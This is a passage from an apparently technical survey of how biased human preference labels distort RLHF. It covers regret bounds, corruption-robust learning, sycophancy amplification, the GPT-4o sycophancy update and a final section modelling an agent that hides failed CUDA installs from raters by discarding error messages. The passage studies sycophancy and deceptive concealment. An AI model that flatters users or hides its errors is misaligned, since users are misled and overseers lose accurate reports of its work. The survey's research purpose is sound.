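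An algorithm that pools all labels as if they were unbiased can do worse than this lower bound. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which such an algorithm has regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$, up to a maximum of order $K$. Its confidence sets allow only for random noise, so they may not contain the true comparison probabilities. This algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it tries options that might be good in order to learn about them, but its confidence sets fail in the same way as in the A/B example. Shi and colleagues' own method gives less weight to rounds with high uncertainty, which brings the regret due to bias back down to order $\omega$. This method is not much use unless the total bias is small.

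Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, also uses a pair of worlds but arrives at a bound that shrinks with more labels, which seems to contradict the A/B argument. In this model a share $\alpha$ of prompts are hard. The two worlds differ only in which answers are better on these prompts. Raters favour the truly better answer on a hard prompt with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. Gaikwad proves that after $n$ queries any algorithm must, in at least one of the worlds, fall short of the best policy by at least

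$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

where $\gamma$ is the average loss from using the policy that is best in the wrong world. If 5% of prompts are hard and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is about $0.17\gamma$ after 100 queries, $0.004\gamma$ after 1,000 and practically zero after 10,000.

The two results differ because they make different assumptions about what the algorithm sees. In Gaikwad's proof, a label on a hard prompt records whether the *truly better* answer won. This happens 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other, so each such label gives some evidence about which world is real. An ordinary preference label records only which answer won. Suppose X is the better answer in the first world and Y is better in the second. Raters choose X 60% of the time in both worlds, because they are right 60% of the time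 in the first and wrong 60% of the time in the second. These labels therefore give no evidence about which world is real.

An algorithm that sees only the winners therefore gets the same data in both worlds. The proof bounds the KL divergence between the two sets of data by $n\alpha\kappa$. Here that divergence is zero, so the same inequality gives a minimum loss of $\gamma/4$ for every $n$. If the worlds are mirror images, the minimum loss is exactly $\gamma/2$, because the algorithm can do no better than guess.

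The same problem affects the remedy in the paper. Gaikwad shows that an oracle which flags the hard prompts would let an algorithm bring the loss below any target $\eta$ with about

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

queries, or some 4,600 for a hundredfold reduction with the figures above. But the algorithm identifies the world by counting how often the truly better answer won on the flagged prompts. With ordinary labels, a flag would warn the developer that raters may be unreliable on a prompt without showing whether to trust their choice or reverse it. The theorem does apply to a developer who can check which answer was correct. For everyone else, the gap is more stubborn than Gaikwad's formula implies.

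### How much protection comes from staying near the reference policy

Many pessimistic methods can still limit the damage from bias, because they keep the trained policy close to the reference policy. This restricts how much more often the trained policy can give an overvalued answer than the reference policy does.

The coverage coefficient turns this into a bound. Let $w$ be the trained policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference policy's. The rise in average bias is the covariance between $w$ and $b$ over the reference policy's answers. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $w$ is $\sqrt{C-1}$, where $C$ is the trained policy's coverage coefficient. So

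$$B(\hat\pi) - B(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\hat\pi) - 1}\,\times\,\mathrm{SD}_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)$$

With many prompts, the standard deviation needs to include only differences between answers to the same prompt.

In the A/B example, the reference policy gives B 1% of the time, so the standard deviation of the bias is about 0.15. A policy with $C = 5$ can therefore raise the average bias by at most 0.30. To reach that limit, it must give B about 21% of the time, which lowers the average true quality from 0.99 to 0.79. Always giving B would lower the quality much further, but would need a coverage coefficient of 100.

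The coefficient in this bound depends on the trained policy's coverage, which did not matter in the earlier guarantee but does once the labels are biased. The bound gives no useful protection to a method that satisfies the pessimistic guarantee without restricting how far the trained policy moves.

Wahi gives a similar bound using the KL divergence. If the evaluator's errors all lie within an interval of width $M$, optimisation can add at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ to the average error. For the policy that gives B 21% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.46 and the bound is 0.72, while the average error actually rises by 0.30. For a policy that always gives B, the bound is 2.3, which exceeds the 1.5-point range of the bias, so it is uninformative. The chi-squared bound is tighter here because it accounts for how rare the overvalued answer is under the reference policy.

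Both bounds are upper limits, and a small distance from the starting policy does not always mean a small error. Wahi gives an example with three equally good outputs that the starting policy produces equally often. The evaluator overrates the second output by one point. One new policy produces the three outputs 70%, 15% and 15% of the time, and another produces them 33%, 40% and 27% of the time. The first is more than twenty times as far from the starting policy by KL divergence, but it produces the overrated output less often than the starting policy does, while the second produces it more often. The first policy's average score is therefore too high by only 0.15, against 0.40 for the second.

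Limiting the distance from the reference policy also gives little protection when the reference policy already makes the mistake often. If it gives B half the time, a new policy can give B every time with a coverage coefficient of only 2. The limit works best against convincing errors that the reference policy rarely makes.

The chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues penalises $C$ directly, so it provides this kind of protection. Suppose the algorithm has learned $r_L$ exactly and maximises the average reward minus $\beta C$. On the A/B prompt it raises B's probability from 1% to about 3.5% when $\beta$ is 0.1, to 26% when $\beta$ is 0.01, and to 100% when $\beta$ is 0.001. But the default $\beta$ in their theorem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, because it is meant to protect only against estimation error, which falls with more data. Under this rule, a developer who started with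 $\beta = 0.1$ at 100 comparisons would use 0.01 at 10,000 and 0.001 at a million, so the protection against bias would disappear as the labels accumulated. A developer worried about bias would have a reason to keep $\beta$ fixed, but that reason does not come from the theorem.

A fixed penalty restrains good changes as much as bad ones. On a prompt where the reference policy gives the *correct* answer 1% of the time, a limit of $C = 5$ keeps the trained policy from giving it more than 21% of the time, however clearly the raters prefer it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off. If neither the reference policy nor the learned reward is good enough, a strong penalty limits how well the trained policy can perform, and a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward.

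### Widening the confidence set to allow for bias

The A/B mistake occurs because the confidence set no longer contains true quality. The developer can prevent this by making the set large enough to include rewards that differ from $r_L$ by a plausible amount of bias. Pessimism then guarantees something about true quality, as intended.

With unlimited data, the interval for B's lead shrinks to 0.5. If the developer knows that raters may overvalue or undervalue B relative to A by up to 1.5 points, the interval for the true lead is −1 to 2. This interval contains both the true lead and zero, so the algorithm stays with the reference policy however many labels it gets. Its regret is only 0.01 in the world where raters are wrong, but 0.495 in the world where they are right, because there it hardly ever uses the better answer.

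The result depends entirely on the assumed bound. If the bound is below 0.5, the interval stays above zero and the algorithm chooses B, but if it is above 0.5, the algorithm stays at the reference policy. The developer cannot use the labels to choose between a bound of 0.1 and a bound of 1.5, because the labels would be the same whether the bias was zero or 1.5 points.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) study this approach for preference training in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They bound the number of bad labels instead of the size of the bias. An adversary may inspect the data and arbitrarily change up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, including both the preference labels and the recorded features of the compared outputs. A consistent human bias fits this model if it changes few enough labels. In the A/B example, the bias raises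 B's votes from about 27 in 100 to 62, so at least 35% of the labels on that prompt are bad. If one comparison in 50 is of this kind and raters judge the others by true quality, the overall share of bad labels is 0.7%.

Their method has three steps. First, it fits the reward to the best-fitting $1-\varepsilon$ share of the comparisons, alternating between setting aside the labels that fit worst and refitting to the rest. Next, when the data do not cover everything, it builds a confidence set around the fitted reward. The slack, averaged over comparisons, is

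$$6\varepsilon H\sqrt{d} \;+\; \frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of features, $H$ the number of steps in each output and $\delta$ the tolerated failure rate. Finally, it applies pessimism to this wider set. The second part of the slack deals with random noise and shrinks as $N$ grows. The first part allows for bad labels and stays the same size per comparison, so the total slack grows as fast as the loss that drove true quality out of the ordinary confidence set.

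The remaining error depends on coverage as well as on $\varepsilon$. Mandal and colleagues prove bounds under three conditions:

| What the data must cover | How the error bound depends on $\varepsilon$ | Reduction if $\varepsilon$ falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which outputs' features can differ (uniform coverage) | $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$, nearly proportional | about 40 times |
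| The target policy's average features, by a stricter measure (bounded generalized coverage ratio) | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 10 times |
| The directions in which the target policy's outputs differ from the compared ones (low relative condition number) | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | about 3 times |

The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ result also requires the condition in the third row. The table shows only how the bounds scale, and omits factors that grow with the number of features and the length of the output.

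None of these errors vanishes with more data. Most of Mandal and colleagues' bounds have the form $g(\varepsilon) + c/\sqrt{N}$, and they assume enough comparisons for the first term to dominate. They say the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ rate arises because that algorithm gets only policies and values from an existing robust method. When the method also returns how the best achievable value changes with the reward, the rate improves to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Part of the error therefore comes from the algorithm and may fall with better methods, but the two-world argument implies that some must remain.

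Removing badly fitting labels has limited use against a consistent bias. On the A/B prompt alone, the votes for A fit worst because they are in the minority, so the trimming step would discard correct votes. Trimming can work only if comparisons on other prompts share features with these and are inconsistent with the votes for B. The theorem for uniform coverage requires the coverage to be at least five times $\varepsilon$ on the paper's scale, which excludes cases where bad labels dominate some part of the data. The theory also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, which is far from how language models are trained today.

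All of these algorithms take $\varepsilon$ as an input. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows why a developer cannot avoid this when coverage is partial. The paper studies learning from numerical rewards and compares another pair of possible worlds. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, 100 for a new treatment with a recorded success rate of 75% and 900 for an old one with a recorded success rate of 50%. The records may be accurate, or the new treatment may really succeed 25% of the time and somebody may have changed 50 of its failures to successes. Those 50 changes would affect 5% of all the records but half of those for the new treatment.

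An algorithm that learns the best choice from clean data must recommend the new treatment, because the records might be clean. If they are not, the success rate is 25 percentage points lower than under the best choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose error vanishes on clean data, there is a corrupted problem in which it loses at least half the reward range with a probability of at least one quarter. A safe algorithm must therefore be given the expected amount of corruption, $\varepsilon$, in advance. This is unnecessary when the data cover everything well, but an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ divided by the coverage remains even with infinite data.

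The hospital example also shows how poor coverage makes bad labels more harmful. With $d$ different actions, at least one makes up at most $1/d$ of the data, and an adversary can concentrate all the changes there. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove a minimum error of order $dH\varepsilon$. With 100 actions, corrupting 1% of the data can be enough to control everything the algorithm learns about one of them. This is a worst case, because human raters don't choose their errors to do the most damage. But they may well find unusual answers the hardest to judge, and then the bias would be concentrated where there is little data.

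*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) proves a guarantee for larger classes of models, with an extra error proportional to $\zeta/n$, where $\zeta$ is the total amount of corruption. If a constant share of labels is wrong, $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the extra error stays constant as more data is added. The algorithm also requires the value of $\zeta$ as an input.

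A developer could instead describe the possible bias by how closely the learned reward tracks true quality overall. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward whose correlation with the learned one is $r$ over the reference policy's behaviour, and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. Let $m$ be the policy's gain in the learned reward, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. Its true gain over the reference policy is then at least

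$$r\,m \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{(C-1) - m^2}$$

when the policy gives no answers that the reference policy never gives. With $C = 5$ and a gain of one standard deviation, this is positive only if the correlation exceeds 0.87. At a correlation of 0.4, the same policy could be 1.2 standard deviations worse than the reference.

$r_L$ can have a high overall correlation with true quality and still completely reverse the ranking on some prompts. The correlation is −1 on the A/B prompt, but a few such prompts would barely change the average over thousands of ordinary ones. The bound accounts for this through the penalty on $C$, which limits how far a policy can concentrate on the exceptions.

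Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their method in five settings, including simulated traffic control and a small language-model task. Its worst-case reward, which it optimises, was higher than that of an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy, and its true reward was competitive. In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters stood in for the flawed reward and one with 8 billion parameters for the true reward, so the experiment did not directly involve mistaken human raters. For each setting, the researchers tried several values of $r$ and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$. Measuring the correlation would require judgments of true quality for at least a sample of the reference policy's answers.

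## How optimization amplifies a bias in the labels

In the A/B example, raters chose the wrong answer 62% of the time, but an algorithm with enough data gave that answer every time. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores higher, so a mild bias in the labels can produce a large change in behaviour. The size of the change depends on the bias and on how hard the developer optimizes.

### Biases that researchers have measured

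The best-studied bias is a preference for agreement. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users when it should correct them. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in five AI assistants. They looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite this as evidence for the kind of bias their theory concerns.

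But agreeing is often the right response, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three public datasets of human choices. A language model graded how far each answer sided with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the answer that sided more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that sided less.

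| Dataset | Gap on all claims | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is justified, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. But the preference was strong for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where it looks like a real label bias.

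They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a reward model that agreement is good in general, even if the raters were always right. That would be an error of generalization, which more comparisons involving false claims could correct.

Style affects raters too. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators overlooked more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the rise in reward during preference training came from longer answers.

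A reward model's preference for a style can be hard to trace to particular labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark 19 features of the texts in HH-RLHF and estimated how much each feature added to a small reward model's scores. Eloquence added 0.81 points, compared with 2.09 for harmlessness. But in an earlier version of the reward model, not yet trained on HH-RLHF, eloquence added 1.40 points, so training on these labels weakened the preference for eloquence instead of creating it.

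### Inconsistency that leans one way

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that errors from inconsistent judgments often don't average out, because many annotators have no settled preference to report. One annotator gave the same exchange (a "Hello" followed by an offer of help) scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

To test whether such inconsistency has a direction, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied within random groups, because some people use more of the scale than others. A ratio near one suggests the theme had little influence on the ratings.

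The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Pooling all the ratings therefore biases them towards leniency, however many people take part. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

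The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

Both figures probably overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. In the appendix, 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two counts divided by the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Removing the less consistent half would flip only the 17, or about 11%.

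The direction of the inconsistency also does not show who is right. These prompts have no independent measure of harm, and a rater who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme would get a high ratio too. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model. Their result is good evidence against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise, but it does not measure label bias.

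### From biased choices to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues trace how a bias in the labels reaches the trained policy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Some answers agree with the user, and others correct the mistake.

Their bias statistic uses only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer $a$ and one correcting answer $c$. For each pair, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the answers that the reference policy would produce:

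$$T = \mathbb{E}_{a,\,c}\left[\log \frac{P(a \succ c)}{P(c \succ a)}\right]$$

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two answers' label-implied rewards. $T$ is therefore the average amount by which $r_L$ scores agreement above correction. So with unlimited data, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when $T$ is positive. $T$ includes any true difference in quality as well as the label bias $b$. In the A/B example, the bias towards the wrong answer is 1.5 points, but $T$ would be only 0.5.

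The average reward can favour correction even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the rest flatter so crudely that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the crude answers have such strongly negative log-odds of winning that $T$ is about −0.09, and the average reward slightly favours correction.

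When choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, a positive $T$ no longer guarantees a positive reward gap, but a large enough $T$ does. Suppose all the choice probabilities, actual and fitted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones differ from the actual ones by two percentage points on average. Then $T$ has to exceed about 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement roughly 56% of the time.

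Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favour agreement. Raters may find it kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's misconception. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so the researchers conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

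### From a biased reward to a changed policy

As before, let $\eta = 1/\beta$ be the training strength, so that the best policy under the KL penalty weights each answer by $e^{\eta r}$. Let $g$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in the rate of agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{\eta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\eta r}\big]}$$

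Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight $w = e^{\eta r}/\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\eta r}]$, which averages one under the reference policy. The new rate of agreement is therefore the reference policy's average of $g \times w$, and the old rate is its average of $g$ times its average of $w$. The difference is the covariance of $g$ and $w$, so training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. The theorem holds for any measurable behaviour, including length or an assertive tone.

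Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's answers agree with a user's false belief, and that each scores one point higher than a correction. The odds of agreement start at one to four, and training at strength $\eta$ multiplies them by $e^{\eta}$. Agreement rises to 40% at strength 1, 65% at strength 2, and 83% at strength 3.

In this two-group case the change also contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the reference policy's rate of agreement, so the change is small when that policy rarely agrees. If 1% of answers agreed at the start, training at strength 2 would raise the rate to about 7%, instead of 65%.

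For weak training, the change in the agreement rate is approximately $\eta$ times the covariance between agreement and reward, so training favours whichever group of answers, agreeing or correcting, has the higher average reward. As training gets stronger, the change depends more on the highest-scoring answers in each group. In the example with crude flattery, correction has a slightly higher average reward, so weak training reduces agreement. Above a strength of about 0.1, training increases agreement because it suppresses the crude flattery and promotes the more appealing kind. Training at strength 1 raises the agreement rate from 20% to 25%.

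Best-of-N selection works similarly, but it uses only the ranking of the answers. Let $U$ be an answer's reward quantile, meaning the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. The change in agreement is then

$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

and a larger $N$ puts more weight on the very top of the ranking. If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, the selected answer is a correction only when all $N$ candidates are. The chance of agreement is therefore $1 - 0.8^N$.

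| Method | Agreement if all agreeing answers outrank all corrections | Agreement if scores overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-4 | 59% | 38% |
| Best-of-16 | 97% | 56% |

The last column assumes that scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and that the agreeing group's average is still one point higher. Even with this overlap, best-of-16 nearly triples the rate of agreement. If the groups do not overlap at all, a lead of 0.01 points has the same effect on best-of-N selection as a lead of one point. With such a small lead, KL-penalised training at strength 1 would hardly change the rate of agreement.

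None of this amplification comes from estimation error. Shapira and colleagues assume the raters' choice probabilities are known, which amounts to unlimited data, and place no limit on the reward model's flexibility. A pessimistic confidence set would therefore not prevent the amplification. Poor coverage does not cause it either. In the example, the policy that agrees 65% of the time has a coverage coefficient of only about 2.3, and even a policy that always agreed would have a coefficient of 5.

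A bias too small to reverse the ranking still does harm. Suppose corrections are truly better by one point, but raters overvalue agreement by 0.6, so corrections lead by only 0.4 in $r_L$. Training at strength 2 then reduces agreement from 20% to 10%, whereas with unbiased raters it would have fallen to about 3%.

### The tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human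 comparisons.

On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar across the reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicted the effect of optimization, using best-of-$N$ selection on answers from a different model. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less common on the others. The others were the majority, so optimization made the model less sycophantic on most prompts. The same model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it.

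The experiment is better evidence for the amplification theory than for a claim about raters. The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so a close relationship was likely, although the tilt carried over to answers from another model. The researchers did not measure how people would choose between these answers. A small reward model trained on limited data may favour agreement because it has not learned the facts, which would be estimation error or a lack of capacity, not label bias.

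The instruction to support the user may also have made the responses more enthusiastic or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or the strength of sentiment. A few prompts, such as one asking for the model's favourite colour, contain no false belief to correct. The 30–40% is therefore a rough estimate of how often these reward models favour agreement, and it is harder to put an upper limit on the share due to raters. A later section covers a penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive to cancel the amplification.

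### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began fully withdrawing the update the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

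OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

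The weights on the signals can determine which behaviour a combined reward favours. Suppose corrections score 0.5 points higher than agreement on the primary signal, but agreement scores one point higher in user feedback. A weighted average favours agreement once user feedback has more than a third of the weight, and more training then makes the policy more sycophantic.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy evaluation among its release checks and decided to trust the users' response. The user trial could not detect a bias in users' preferences, because it measured those same preferences.

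OpenAI's account is better evidence about the failure of the checks than about the cause of the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Sycophancy persisted after the GPT-4o episode. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, that compared 11 models with people responding to the same requests for advice. People endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. Some English-language reports gave the difference as 49%, but Lee argues that percentage points fit the other published figures better. On about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters thought the author was in the wrong,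 the models sided with the author 51% of the time.

The same study included an experiment with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these people's ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that had misled them.

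Language models' tendency to agree with users may even be growing. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes another Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three got worse, including this tendency.

Label bias is only one possible cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. They did not retrain the models, so a model can become more sycophantic without any new labels.

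Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on successive versions of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

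These results are consistent with the covariance theorem, which predicts that sycophancy will increase on some prompts and decrease on others. If the reward favours correction on most prompts, the average over a whole test may well fall. The theorem also implies that training has little effect on a behaviour that is already nearly universal. One of the models agreed with users' opinions in 91.8% of cases both before and after preference training. The results do, however, challenge the common assumption that raters' preferences account for most of the sycophancy in a finished model.

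The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, already shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. But they mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training abandoned its answer after such objections more often than its base model did. That training included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the finding does not show that the labels caused the change.

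Figures from different studies are hard to compare because small changes in a test can alter its result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

Raters may also have had an indirect effect on the models in the study by Yang and colleagues. In all three model families, the answers marked as preferred leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears to start in fine-tuning may therefore have begun with the people who rated an earlier model's answers.

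## What happens when raters see only part of the work

The raters in the sycophancy studies could read each answer in full. When a model installs software or searches the web, much of its work is hidden from raters, who judge it from a log or a final message. ChatGPT users, for example, don't see the web pages the model has read, but they can still give its answer a thumbs-up.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what preference training does when raters see only part of the work. Apart from random variation in their choices, the only weakness of the raters in its model is a lack of information. They know what they want and weigh the possibilities sensibly. The resulting label bias can therefore arise even with careful raters who share the developer's standard of quality.

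### How the work looks to the rater

A run, written $s$, is everything that happens while the model works on a task. The rater sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $\mu(s' \mid o)$, the probability that run $s'$ produced that observation. The rater scores the observation by averaging true quality over the possible runs, weighted by this belief, and chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

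Ordinary preference training ignores the middle step. It credits the score to the run that actually took place, so the label-implied reward of a run is

$$r_L(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, r^*(s')$$

Two runs that leave the same log get the same reward, however different they are. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given run always produces the same observation, training with unlimited comparisons maximises the average of $r_L$, so it finds the policy whose work looks best to the raters. The same holds for DPO.

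The label bias $b = r_L - r^*$ is positive for some runs and negative for others, and Lang and colleagues treat the two cases separately. A policy's overestimation error, $E^+(\pi)$, is the average of $\max(0, b)$ over its runs, and its underestimation error, $E^-(\pi)$, is the average of $\max(0, -b)$. How good a policy looks is then

$$J_L(\pi) = J^*(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

A policy can therefore gain approval by doing better work, by getting raters to overrate more of it, or by getting them to underrate less of it. Two behaviours are worrying. Compared with another policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error and looks better. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but is truly worse, because it has given up value to avoid looking bad. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. Deceptive inflation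 counts as deception only in the sense that training systematically favours behaviour that leaves raters with false beliefs.

The main theorem compares a truly best policy with a best-looking one that has a higher $J_L$ but a lower $J^*$. If observations are deterministic, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. By the equation above, its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher, so it must have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$ or both. A higher $E^+$ together with the higher $J_L$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $E^-$ together with the lower $J^*$ is overjustification.

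The theorem gives no minimum for the harm, which can be tiny. Overestimation also does not prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct one case where raters overrate an optimal policy and another where they underrate a suboptimal one.

### An agent that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Raters see only the log, and the agent can add a short instruction to the CUDA command to discard any error messages.

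Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs a further $r$, because the user dislikes concealment. A log that reports the drivers and does not mention CUDA is ambiguous: the agent may have stopped there, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Let $p_H$ be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. With $r = 1$ the possible outcomes are:

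| What happened after the drivers were in place | What the log shows | True quality | Quality as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped | Drivers only | 1 | $1 - 6p_H$ |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | $1 - 6p_H$ |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |

Hiding a failure pays if the drivers-only log looks better than a visible error, that is, if $1 - 6p_H > -4$. For a general penalty the condition is

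$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, hiding a failure is advantageous unless raters are at least 83% sure that a drivers-only log conceals one. If raters disliked concealment more, with $r = 5$, the threshold would be 50%.

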